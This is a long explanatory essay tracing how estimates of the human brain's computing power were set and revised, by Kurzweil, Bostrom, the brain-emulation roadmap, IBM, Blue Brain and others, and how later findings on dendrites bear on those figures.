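By November 2011 the K computer had reached 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's working figure for the brain, about when he had predicted a supercomputer would. He could have kept the brain ahead of the machines by switching to his higher figure, 10^19, but in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he gave 10^14, the bottom of his 2005 range.

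Kurzweil kept the lower figure, 10^14, in his 2024 book. *Will our children become cyborgs?* contrasts it with his 2005 figure of 10^16. By 2024 the fastest machine was about 10,000 times more powerful than a brain by Kurzweil's estimate. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, a longevity website's page about the book, includes his recollection of arguing for about 10^14 in a 1993 debate with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI.

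| Year | A machine of equal ability | A copy of a person's brain | Power of ten the fastest supercomputer had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 (as recalled in 2024) | 10^14 | | 10^10 |
| 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | | 10^12 |
| 2005 | 10^14 to 10^15, with 10^16 as the working figure | 10^19 | 10^14 |
| 2012 | 10^14 | | 10^16 |
| 2024 | 10^14 | | 10^18 |

The 1993 figure was recalled three decades later, and it doesn't fit easily with Kurzweil's 1990 book. According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, the book put human vision alone at the equivalent of 100 trillion multiplications per second. If vision is about a tenth of the brain, as Moravec estimated in 1978, the whole brain would need 10^15 per second. Even without the 1993 figure, the estimate for a machine that matches the brain's ability fell between 1999 and 2024.

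An optimist can also have reasons to lower an estimate. Supercomputers had passed 10^16 calculations per second, but Kurzweil's forecasts were mainly about what $1,000 would buy, and that hardware was behind schedule. In 2005 he projected that a personal computer would reach 10^16 by 2025, and he thought special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet could bring the date forward to about 2020. At the chip price Carlsmith gave for 2020, $1,000 bought roughly 10^13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's own figures give a similar result. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. A personal computer in 2005 performed a little over 10^9 calculations per second, so the same money would now buy a little over 10^13.

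That is about a thousandth of 10^16 but only a tenth of 10^14. The reviewer fitted a line to the book's chart of computing per dollar and found a tenfold improvement every 61 months. At that rate, hardware would take about 15 more years to reach Kurzweil's old figure and five to reach the new one. In the same introduction, he writes that the world has kept on schedule for the Singularity, his name for the merging of people with AI, which he still expects around 2045. With the old brain figure, the hardware would have looked much further behind that schedule.

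Still, this is weak evidence of a motive. Kurzweil had returned to 10^14 by 2012, 13 years before the 2025 deadline, and he had never ruled that figure out, since two of his three estimates in 2005 were exactly 10^14. He also had little reason to adjust the estimate in either direction, because he never thought the exact figure mattered much. In 2005 he wrote that if his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would arrive only about eight years later.

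### Bostrom's range of 1998

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a case that machines much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field might arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He needed to know when computers would have enough raw power, so he calculated

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17,

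and rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. The product is really in bits per second, so Bostrom was counting each bit as an operation. With one operation per signal, the total would be 5 × 10^16.

Bostrom treated 10^17 as an upper bound. "The true value cannot be much higher than this", he wrote, but he thought it might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. If a thousand neurons carry one message, a program could replace the group with something simpler. His lower bound was Moravec's 10^14, a thousand times less.

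Bostrom defended this lower figure against the objection that the retina might be unusually redundant, so that a program could replace it with little computation while the rest of the brain would need more. He saw no reason to think it was. Finding edges is simpler than higher thought, he argued, so evolution has probably optimised the retina more thoroughly, and the cortex should have at least as much redundancy to remove. That is plausible, but the two could differ in other ways. For example, the cortex learns throughout life, and Moravec's detections involve nothing comparable.

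Bostrom also explained when each bound would apply. The lower one, 10^14, is enough for a programmer who knows how to replace groups of a thousand neurons with efficient code. A programmer who can only simulate neurons one by one needs 10^17. Bostrom expected that by the time anyone could build a working brain from simulated neurons, they would also know how to simplify it. But if they can learn how only by first building a whole working brain, the simplification comes too late to help build the first human-level AI. The higher figure was therefore also an estimate of what it might take to match a person's ability if imitating the brain turned out to be the only way to do it.

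In a note to the calculation, Bostrom considered raising his estimate. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and he thought a simulation might need steps of about one millisecond to reproduce this. His rate of 100 signals per second corresponded to steps of ten milliseconds, so the finer steps would raise the estimate tenfold, to about 10^18. He left it unchanged because the other figures in his calculation seemed too high, and he remarked that a tenfold increase would delay the upper bound by only three to five years.

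### How he responded when the hardware arrived

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, and predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. They reached 10^14 in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018, both within the predicted ranges.

Bostrom could not easily dismiss these dates. He had argued that AI failed in the 1970s and 1980s because its computers were about as powerful as an insect's brain, and that this cause would disappear once the hardware caught up. But he allowed for some delay, so a fast machine that couldn't think in 2005 did not contradict him. He thought AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years after the first machine of the required speed appeared to get one, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand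 the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012.

He added four postscripts to the paper. In October 1998 he noted that the US government had ordered a computer capable of 10^13 operations per second, which put the trend on schedule or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he reported that IBM was planning one capable of more than 10^15 for about 2005, and he thought hardware was improving somewhat faster than expected. He did not change his estimate of the brain's computing power in either postscript.

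In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom wrote that Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, exceeding Moravec's estimate of the brain's power. He acknowledged that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He left the lower figure unchanged and supported it with new evidence, a functional estimate based on the early stages of hearing that also came out at 10^14.

In the same postscript, Bostrom derived a much higher figure from the Blue Brain project, which the Swiss university EPFL and IBM had launched that May. The project aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in real time on a computer with 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. He said this was a hundred times his 1998 estimate for simulating neurons because Blue Brain's neurons were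 much more detailed.

His scaling is hard to reproduce. A brain of 10^11 neurons contains as many neurons as 10^7 such columns, so

10^7 × 22.8 × 10^12 = 2.3 × 10^20,

ten times what he gave. He may have been counting only the neocortex, which holds a minority of the brain's neurons. In either case, the calculation starts from the speed of the computer the project had, not from a measurement of what the simulation needed. If IBM had supplied a machine twice as fast, the same sum would have given a brain estimate twice as high.

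Bostrom wrote that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would give hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing power needed for human intelligence, so 10^14 could still be enough.

In his last postscript, in March 2008, Bostrom presented the forecast more cautiously. He explained that by outlining "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, he had not meant to deny that there was a case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. The hardware had arrived but superintelligence had not, and he expressed more doubt about the date without changing his estimate of the brain's computing power.

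### The roadmap of 2008

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to scan a brain and run the result as a program. They estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for simplified models of populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules.

The requirement climbs so steeply because all three terms of an emulation estimate increase at once. Dividing each neuron into short stretches of dendrite produces thousands of times as many parts. Each part has more quantities to track, such as voltage and the state of several kinds of channel. Smaller parts also tend to change faster, so the simulation needs more updates per second.

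AI Impacts also gives the earliest years in which the roadmap expected hardware to be fast enough for the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured. It lists separate years for supercomputers and for a million dollars' worth of ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputers | Commodity computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
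| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome (adds the cells' metabolism) | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

Frontier reached 10^18 in 2022, three years after the roadmap's projected date for supercomputers. Moving from the lowest of these levels to the highest delays the projected date by 25 years for supercomputers and 45 years for ordinary computers.

The level closest to Bostrom's own calculation of 1998 is the network of spiking neurons, where the figure went from 10^17 to 10^18. The note in his original paper offers a simple way to account for the difference. With his 1998 synapses and steps of one millisecond, the network needs

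5 × 10^14 synapses × 1,000 updates per second = 5 × 10^17 updates per second,

and at two operations per update this comes to 10^18. The roadmap may have reached its figure by a different route, but the increase is no larger than the one Bostrom had considered and rejected ten years earlier. It certainly doesn't need a new discovery to explain it. Nor can it be a response to machines overtaking the old figure, since the fastest computer of 2008 was still a hundred times slower than 10^17.

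The figures of 10^22 and 10^25 are harder to reconcile with what Bostrom had written. In 1998 he bet that a simulation could replace neurons with simple, standardised elements. He said neuroscientists could use any amount of computing power on a single neuron, but only because they wanted to model its chemistry as well as the behaviour that matters to the network. By 2008 some people at the workshop thought a successful emulation might have to include that chemistry. The poll recorded their opinions, not test results, and people who attend a workshop on copying brains are not a random sample of neuroscientists. But the poll was about how much detail is necessary, so a change of subject can't fully explain the higher figures.

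### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

Kurzweil and Bostrom can reply to the charge of changing their standard that they had two all along. One is for a machine that can do what people can do, by any method, and the other is for a copy of a particular brain, which has to behave like that person, with the same memories and habits. An engineer building the machine can leave out any biological detail that doesn't help. Someone making the copy often can't tell which details hold the person's memories, and so has a reason to keep them all. We should therefore expect the copy to need far more computing power, even if nobody learns anything new about neurons.

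The dates mostly support this reply. Kurzweil's figure for matching the brain's ability fell after machines had passed it, and Bostrom kept his lower figure when Blue Gene/L overtook it. Kurzweil's 10^19 and Bostrom's 2 × 10^19 both appeared in 2005, the year supercomputers passed 10^14, which looks suspicious. But each man said in the same text that the lower figure would probably, or might, be enough, and explained what the higher one was for.

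Other people labelled the figures less carefully. Users of a later online questionnaire about the future of AI could estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain, or load a ready-made answer attributed to an expert. Bostrom's answer was centred on about 2 × 10^19 and cited his 1998 paper, but the number came from the 2005 postscript, and his 1998 range was 10^14 to 10^17. Kurzweil's answer was centred between 10^14 and 10^15 and omitted his figure of 10^19. Both men had published a low figure and a high one, but the questionnaire used Bostrom's high figure and Kurzweil's low one, which made them seem to disagree by a factor of more than 10,000.

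The reply has a weak point, because copying a brain is also one way to build a machine of equal ability, and may be the only way if nobody can write the program directly. Bostrom's 1998 upper bound rested on that possibility. A forecaster can start with the low figure and, once machines pass it, say that people will have to copy the brain after all, without changing either number. *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that Kurzweil left himself this option in his 2024 book. If 10^14 calculations per second turned out not to be enough, he wrote, computers would soon be able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron. He was still defending 10^14 at the time, so he had not used the option. In the roadmap, simulating a brain's proteins takes more than 10^25 FLOP/s, at least a hundred billion times his estimate.

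## Brain simulation projects and the exaflop figure

While Kurzweil and Bostrom estimated on paper what a simulated brain would need, two groups were using IBM Blue Gene supercomputers to simulate small parts of real brains. Dharmendra Modha led one at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram led the other, the Blue Brain project in Switzerland. Both groups eventually estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10^18 FLOP/s, or one exaflop, although their simulated neurons were very different.

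### IBM's cat-sized cortex

In November 2009 Modha's group announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex. It ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) described a model with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses. Each neuron had a single compartment, so the program tracked one voltage for the whole cell and ignored the shape of its dendrites. The synapses could change strength, and the wiring followed statistics from real cats' cortex. Waves of activity spread through the model much as they do in living tissue, but the model did not reproduce any of a cat's behavior.

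Modha (2009) used this work to estimate what a human cortex would need. The largest model was 4.5 percent of the size of a human cortex, Dawn offered 0.5 petaflops (5 × 10^14 FLOP/s), and the simulation ran at 1/83 of real time. He concluded that a human-scale simulation in real time would take more than an exaflop. He didn't show the sum, but his numbers give

5 × 10^14 ÷ 0.045 × 83 = 9.2 × 10^17.

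Dividing Dawn's memory by 0.045 in the same way gives 3.2 petabytes, and Modha allowed for four. He extended the trend in supercomputer speeds and expected a suitable machine in 2019.

The 83 is the least certain number in the calculation. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Modha described the simulation as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, which would put the human cortex between 10^18 and 10^19. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues gave the slowdown as a factor of 643 for each hertz of average firing rate. If every neuron fires once a second, the requirement is 7 × 10^18.

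Like Bostrom's calculation for Blue Brain, this estimate counts every operation the machine could have performed, whether or not the simulation needed it. In 83 seconds Dawn could perform about 4 × 10^16 operations. The program updated each neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, so about 2,600 operations were available for each update. Updating a single-compartment neuron takes far fewer. Dawn probably spent much of the time fetching data and passing spikes between processors, and better software could have lowered the estimate without any new knowledge of the brain.

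### The lower figure from the same year

In March 2009, eight months before the cat announcement, Modha had given a much lower number. He told a meeting that a computer comparable to the human brain would need more than 38 thousand trillion operations per second (3.8 × 10^16) and 3,584 terabytes of memory, according to Scientific American's *Computers have a lot to learn from the human brain, engineers say*. The next month, *Brain On a Chip* (2009), an article in the magazine *h+*, gave a slightly different version of the estimate, 36.8 petaflops and 3.2 petabytes.

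The second version matches an earlier IBM simulation of a rat-sized cortex. Modha (2007) described 55 million neurons in the 8 terabytes of a Blue Gene/L, a machine that Scientific American rated at 92 trillion operations per second. IBM counted 22 billion neurons in the human cortex, 400 times as many, so

92 × 10^12 × 400 = 3.68 × 10^16,

and 8 terabytes × 400 = 3.2 petabytes. That this is where the figures came from is an inference, but both match exactly.

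The March sum does not account for the rat simulation running about ten times slower than real time. Correcting for that would have given 3.7 × 10^17. Without the factor of 83, the November sum gives 1.1 × 10^16, which is lower than the March figure. Modha's estimate therefore rose about 25-fold within a year because the later figure was for a simulation running in real time. The rise was not due to computers catching up, since the fastest machine of 2009 was still some 20 times too slow for the March figure.

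### Markram's exaflop

Markram wanted neurons with branches. Markram (2006) described Blue Brain's column, which was modelled on the cortex of a two-week-old rat. His software could divide each neuron into as many as 10,000 compartments, with more than a dozen kinds of ion channel (the pores that control a cell's voltage) in each. The project's Blue Gene had a peak speed of 22.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s and could hold up to 100,000 such neurons. Markram estimated that a human brain, with 100 billion, would take about a million times as much computing power:

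22.4 × 10^12 × 10^6 = 2.2 × 10^19.

This is close to the 2 × 10^19 that Bostrom had derived from the same project a few months earlier, so he too may have scaled up from the 100,000 neurons the machine could hold instead of the 10,000 in the column. That would explain the factor of ten missing from his calculation. Markram thought more efficient software could cut the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17. Specialised chips might reduce it further.

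By February 2012 the figure was an exaflop, which Nature's news feature *Brain in a Box* gave as the power required for Markram's proposed model of everything from genes to behaviour. Markram made a more modest claim that June in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. He wrote that petaflops were enough to model a rat's 200 million neurons at the cellular level, that the 89 billion in a human brain would need an exascale machine, and that even that machine could not run a simulation at the molecular level. Scaling up one petaflop by the number of neurons gives 4.5 × 10^17 flops for the human brain at the cellular level.

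So his figure for cellular detail didn't rise steadily. The 2012 figure was about a twentieth of what he had calculated in 2006 before allowing for better software, and at least five times what he had hoped better software would reduce it to. In 2018 he reportedly estimated that a molecular simulation would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, or 400 billion exaflops. But that estimate is for the level of detail he had excluded in 2012, and the 2008 roadmap shows similar jumps between levels.

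An exaflop is also surprisingly little for neurons as detailed as Markram's. It allows each of 89 billion neurons 1.1 × 10^7 operations per second. If each neuron has 1,000 compartments, a tenth of the maximum in 2006, each compartment gets about 11,000 operations per second. At IBM's rate of 10,000 updates per second, that is about one operation per update, too few to simulate a dozen kinds of ion channel. The simulation would have to run much slower than real time or use simpler neurons, and neither article gave a speed.

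### Did the machine determine the level of detail?

In 2006 Markram wrote that his computer could simulate either 100,000 complex neurons or 100 million simple ones, a thousand times as many. If a human cortex made of IBM's simple neurons needs an exaflop, a brain made of Markram's complex ones should need roughly 10^21 flops, or a thousand exaflops. Yet both groups named an exaflop, which was also the speed of the next generation of supercomputers. Modha's figure was for a simulation running in real time and Markram's perhaps was not, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, it is hard to believe that both groups arrived at the same number from biology.

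Markram openly linked the level of detail in his brain models to the available hardware. In a 2006 paper, he argued that Blue Gene allowed "a quantum leap" in the level of detail at which the brain could be modelled. Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains* described the machine, at $2 million per rack, as affordable enough for him to attempt the project. Patrick Aebischer, the president of Markram's university, told Nature, "Henry gave us an excuse to buy a Blue Gene."

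Markram then led the Human Brain Project, a consortium that sought up to €1 billion from the European Union. Its October 2010 proposal promised models with "as much biological detail as technically possible". A project with that aim can use a computer of any size. The proposal called for supercomputers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest of the day, which ran at a little over 10^15 FLOP/s, and listed designing an exascale machine among the project's goals. By 2014, the project had secured the money and planned an intermediate system of about 50 petaflops for 2016–18. Full brain simulations were to follow on exascale machines, which suppliers expected to offer in about 2021–22, according to insideHPC's *How the Human Brain Project will Push Supercomputing* (2014).

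Markram wanted a detailed model before computers could run one. According to Nature, he had wanted to understand the brain in the smallest possible detail since he was a student, and his plan for a unified model dates from the 1990s, when an exaflop computer was out of reach. He also argued that modellers who leave out the biology can't be sure that their model's behaviour has anything to do with how the brain works. But the available hardware seems to have determined how much detail he proposed at each stage, because a ten-year project has to plan around machines it can expect to use. The exaflop figure is therefore better evidence of what those machines could run than of what a brain requires.

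Many neuroscientists thought he had included far too much. At a meeting in Bern in January 2012, critics argued that a model so detailed might be no easier to understand than the brain. Kevan Martin of Zurich's Institute for Neuroinformatics pointed out that the simulated tissue had no input from sense organs and produced almost no interesting behaviour. Later that year a group at the University of Waterloo published Spaun, a model with two million simple neurons that could perform eight different tasks. Communications of the ACM noted that Blue Brain's simulations were far from replicating such tasks.

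Markram thought IBM had included too little detail. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010), he called the cat paper a "hoax" and a "scam" in an open letter to IBM. Neither side could test how much detail was enough, because nobody had built a simulated cortex that did what a real one does.

### From the cost of a simulation to the speed of a brain

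Modha's exaflop was the computing power needed to run one program on one type of computer. Some early coverage made this clear. TechNewsWorld quoted him as saying that an exaflop and four petabytes would make possible "a near real-time human cortex-scale simulation". Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* also presented the figure as the requirement for a real-time simulation.

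Other articles blurred the distinction. The March 2009 report had already described 3.8 × 10^16 as the speed of a computer "comparable to the human brain". Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) introduced the cat simulation by saying that even the fastest supercomputers could not match the brain's "overall processing power". A reader who sees that sentence next to the 4.5 percent will naturally take the simulation as a measurement of that power. Later popular articles gave the brain's speed as an exaflop without the conditions attached to the original estimate. That estimate covered only the cortex, used neurons without branches, and counted the machine's peak speed whether or not the program used it.

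The exaflop figure could overstate the brain's computing power, because simulating a machine can take more computing power than the machine itself has. A program that imitates an old computer on a new one, for example, often needs many times the old machine's speed. The figure could also be too low if the branches that IBM left out perform important computations.

IBM's next simulations could have led to a much lower figure than an exaflop, because one of them reached human scale, judged by number of synapses, on a machine with less than a fiftieth of that computing power. Modha (2012) reported a run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses on 16 racks of a newer Blue Gene, 388 times slower than real time. The group then used all 96 racks of Sequoia, a machine of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and reached 100 trillion synapses. Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100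 Trillion Synapses* (2012) noted that this target was based on the number in the human brain, and repeated IBM's warning that it had not built a realistic brain.

### Memory and communication

IBM's simulations grew almost exactly in line with the memory of its computers.

| Date and scale | Memory (terabytes) | Synapses | Bytes per synapse | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006, 40% of a mouse cortex | 1 | 50 billion | 20 | 10 |
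| April 2007, rat cortex | 8 | 448 billion | 18 | 10 |
| March 2009, 1% of a human cortex | 32 | 2 trillion | 16 | 100 to 1,000 |
| November 2009, cat cortex | 144 | 10 trillion | 14 | 100 to 1,000 |

A simulation can run on a slow computer if the user waits, but not on one with too little memory to hold the model. Faster supercomputers don't necessarily have enough memory. TOP500's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing* warned that exascale machines were unlikely to meet the project's needs without much more memory than they would otherwise have.

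R&D World's *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* (March 2018) reported that petascale machines could represent about 1 percent of the brain's neurons, and that computers 10 to 100 times faster could represent only slightly more. The software wasted memory by making each processor keep a record for every neuron in the network, including those with no connections to the cells it was simulating. A new algorithm removed this requirement, so that about 10 percent of the brain would fit in the same amount of memory.

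Communication also limits brain simulations, because processors must exchange spikes and stay in step, and adding processors doesn't reduce that work. *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* (Végh, 2019) applies that law to this problem. Under the law, if a millionth of a program's work must happen in sequence, no number of processors can make it run more than a million times faster. Végh concluded that this restricts full-scale brain simulation on conventional processors.

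Even a small network can run slower than real time on computers with ample arithmetic speed for it. Slides by Furber, the engineer behind the brain-inspired computer SpiNNaker, describe a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 285 million synapses. SpiNNaker ran it in real time, while the best earlier versions ran at a third of that speed on a supercomputer and half that speed on a graphics processor.

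### DeepSouth and the exascale machines

In December 2023 Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth, a computer it said would rival the brain at 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, or about 2 × 10^14. Supercomputers had passed an exaflop the year before, so the estimate of the brain's computing power appears to have fallen more than four-thousandfold from the exaflop figure.

Most of the difference comes from the units. A synaptic operation is the handling of one signal at one synapse, which can take many floating-point operations. Furber's slides list up to 10^15 signals per second for a brain with 10^14 synapses and label the requirement "exascale compute", which works out to 1,000 FLOP per signal. At that rate, DeepSouth's figure is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The remaining factor of four or five arises because DeepSouth's figure assumes about two signals per synapse per second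 instead of ten.

The university was promoting a machine and chose an estimate that it could match, whereas the Human Brain Project wanted a future machine and quoted an estimate beyond the reach of any existing computer. Published estimates vary so widely that neither had to invent one. The announcement was about the computer's capacity and didn't report a simulation of a working brain.

Simulations have since reached the human number of neurons. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a network of 86 billion simple spiking neurons running on about 14,000 graphics processors. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 550 per neuron, roughly half as many as a brain with 10^14 synapses. The Human Brain Project had planned its main computer for the German research centre at Jülich, and in 2021 two of the project's leading scientists still expected brain research to need exascale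 computing (Medical Xpress, *Human Brain Project*, 2021). The project ended in 2023, two years before the centre's exascale machine, JUPITER, arrived. In 2025 researchers at Jülich reported that a network of simple neurons could scale on JUPITER to about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, close to the size of a human cortex.

Detailed neurons remain far more expensive. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions reported a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about nine million branching neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each simulated second took 32 seconds. IBM's count of 22 billion neurons in the human cortex is about 2,400 times as many, and Fugaku runs at roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the simulation used the whole machine, a human cortex in real time would need

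4 × 10^17 × 2,400 × 32 = 3 × 10^22.

Like IBM's estimate, this one is based on the machine's full speed. It is about 30,000 times the exaflop quoted for Markram's detailed brain in 2012, and close to the 10^22 that the 2008 roadmap had given for simulating the cells' electrical behaviour.

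## What findings about dendrites and synapses did to the figures

Most of the gap between an exaflop and 10^22 FLOP/s comes from simulating dendrites, the branches of neurons. IBM's simulated neurons had no branches, while those in the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had many, and each stretch of branch has to be computed separately. If real dendrites only carry signals to the cell body, a program can leave them out with little loss of accuracy. But if they do part of the brain's computing, any estimate that allows one operation per signal at a synapse is too low, and authors who raised their figures were correcting a mistake.

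### How a dendrite computes

The simplest model of a cell, a point neuron, adds up the weights of all synapses that have just received a spike, and fires if the total is high enough. The location of the synapses makes no difference in this model, but it can matter a great deal in a cortical neuron, because many synapses there have channels called NMDA receptors. These let current in only when a signal has arrived and the local voltage is already raised. The current raises the voltage further, which opens more channels nearby. If enough neighbouring synapses are active at once, the branch produces its own electrical surge, an NMDA spike. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes these spikes as local events in the outer branches, and distinguishes them from the more widespread calcium spikes at the top of the dendritic tree. In the paper's model of human cells, an NMDA spike took about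 20 synapses acting together on one branch.

If 20 synapses on one branch receive a signal at the same moment, they may set off a spike there that strongly excites the cell. If the synapses are on 20 different branches, their small effects merely add up. A point neuron has no branches, so its response is the same in both cases.

Such a cell can be described as a two-layer network. Each branch adds its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, so that weak totals have little effect and strong ones level off. The cell body then adds up the branches' outputs. Experiments and simulations had suggested this pattern, according to *Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses*. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel tested it on a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex.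 Carlsmith reports that the two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in the simulated cell's responses, against 82 percent for a one-layer network. They did not test living tissue, so the result shows only that two layers summarize the simulated cell's behavior well.

In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues added to the case with recordings from slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They reported an unusual dendritic spike that was largest when the input was only just strong enough to trigger it, and shrank as the input grew. A dendrite with such spikes can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a point neuron cannot do with any weights. The group showed this in a model cell but did not observe a neuron doing it in a living brain.

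Dendrites are also active in living animals. Carlsmith cites measurements from 2017 in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. The researchers suggested that these spikes might dominate the brain's energy use. Energy is scarce in the brain, so activity that uses this much of it probably does something useful. This activity also affects which spikes the cell sends to other cells, so it matters even for a machine that only has to match the brain's abilities, not copy the brain faithfully.

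These findings also cast some doubt on functional estimates. Moravec based his on the retina, which lacks some prominent kinds of dendritic computation, so he may have chosen a part of the brain that takes unusually little computing power to imitate.

### What the branches should cost

Even if dendrites compute, they need not multiply the estimate by much. Carlsmith gives an argument that he credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. A dendrite is a tree, and each branch works only on its own inputs. A point neuron with 1,000 synapses needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear step, such as the S-shaped curve. At ten operations for that step, the total is 1,010. Now divide the synapses among ten branches:

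10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120.

The branches add 11 percent to the estimate. A dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so on these assumptions branching could increase the estimate at most about elevenfold.

This works only if both models redo the whole calculation at every time step. A synapse-counting estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a signal arrives, which may be once a second, but a branch's voltage may need updating every millisecond. Carlsmith notes that with 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron, this could raise the estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He thought it might be possible to update the branches less often, but that is unsettled, and the update rate matters more to the estimate than the number of branches.

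There is also some doubt about how often dendrites use these abilities. *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits* (2015) acknowledged that nobody knew how nonlinear dendrites contribute to computation in circuits. It proposed that they help a cell read signals from neurons whose activity is correlated, and its theory predicted how two types of pyramidal cell responded when experimenters stimulated patterns of synapses with light. In a 2018 study that Carlsmith lists, a single nonlinear step for the whole dendritic tree predicted a simulated cell's voltage with over 90 percent accuracy when the inputs resembled those in a living brain. A cell may therefore have dozens of branches that can act independently, yet be described fairly well much of the time by a model that treats them as one unit.

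### A deep network for one neuron

The most striking evidence for a higher figure came from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020). The three researchers, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the simulation random patterns of spikes at its synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes every millisecond. Each network had to predict both from the same input.

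Shallow networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 units each succeeded. It explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 on predicting spikes, where 1 would mean that it always gave a higher spike probability to a millisecond with a spike than to one without. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors' currents from the simulation, leaving excitatory signals to act only through another type of receptor, one layer of 128 hidden units was enough. So the difficulty came mostly from the NMDA receptors, which let neighbouring synapses reinforce each other.

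The journal *Neuron* published the work in 2021, and people began to restate the result as a number of artificial neurons. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own institute, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. In a forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, St Jules (2021) gave the equivalent as about a thousand units in five to eight layers, and concluded that people who had ignored this had probably underestimated animal brains relative to artificial networks.

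These numbers understate the computing involved, because each unit has thousands of connections. Carlsmith worked out the cost with help from Beniaguev. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over a window of 35 milliseconds in 128 units, which takes

1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions.

The other six layers take 3.4 million more of each. Rounding the total up to 10 million, and repeating it every millisecond, gives

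10^7 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron,

and for 10^11 neurons,

2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

That is 100,000 times Kurzweil's 1999 estimate. However, the last step assumes that every neuron in the brain takes as much computation to imitate as one of the most elaborate types. Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, points out that about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, each with about four dendrites and 15 incoming synapses. Using only the 22 billion neurons that IBM counted in the cortex lowers the estimate to 4 × 10^20.

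A more serious problem is that the network's size partly reflects how badly that type of network suits the task. Its layers process a fixed window of past input and have no memory, while a neuron's voltage carries over from one moment to the next. Beniaguev and his colleagues said that their network was an upper bound and that a much smaller one might do as well, and they released their data so that others could look for one.

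Carlsmith mentioned that possibility as one reason not to treat the result as strong evidence. He also noted that the computer needed to predict a system may be able to do things the system can't. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that predicts it. The researchers had proposed a direct test, which was to teach a living cortical neuron a task that the network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be powerful evidence for the high figure.

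### The same neuron for far less

Three years later, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) fitted the Jerusalem group's data using less computation. The unit they described in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* has its own slowly fading memory. At each step it combines its inputs with its memory, passes them through a small network, and updates the memory. It needed about 20 memory values, each able to last at least 25 milliseconds.

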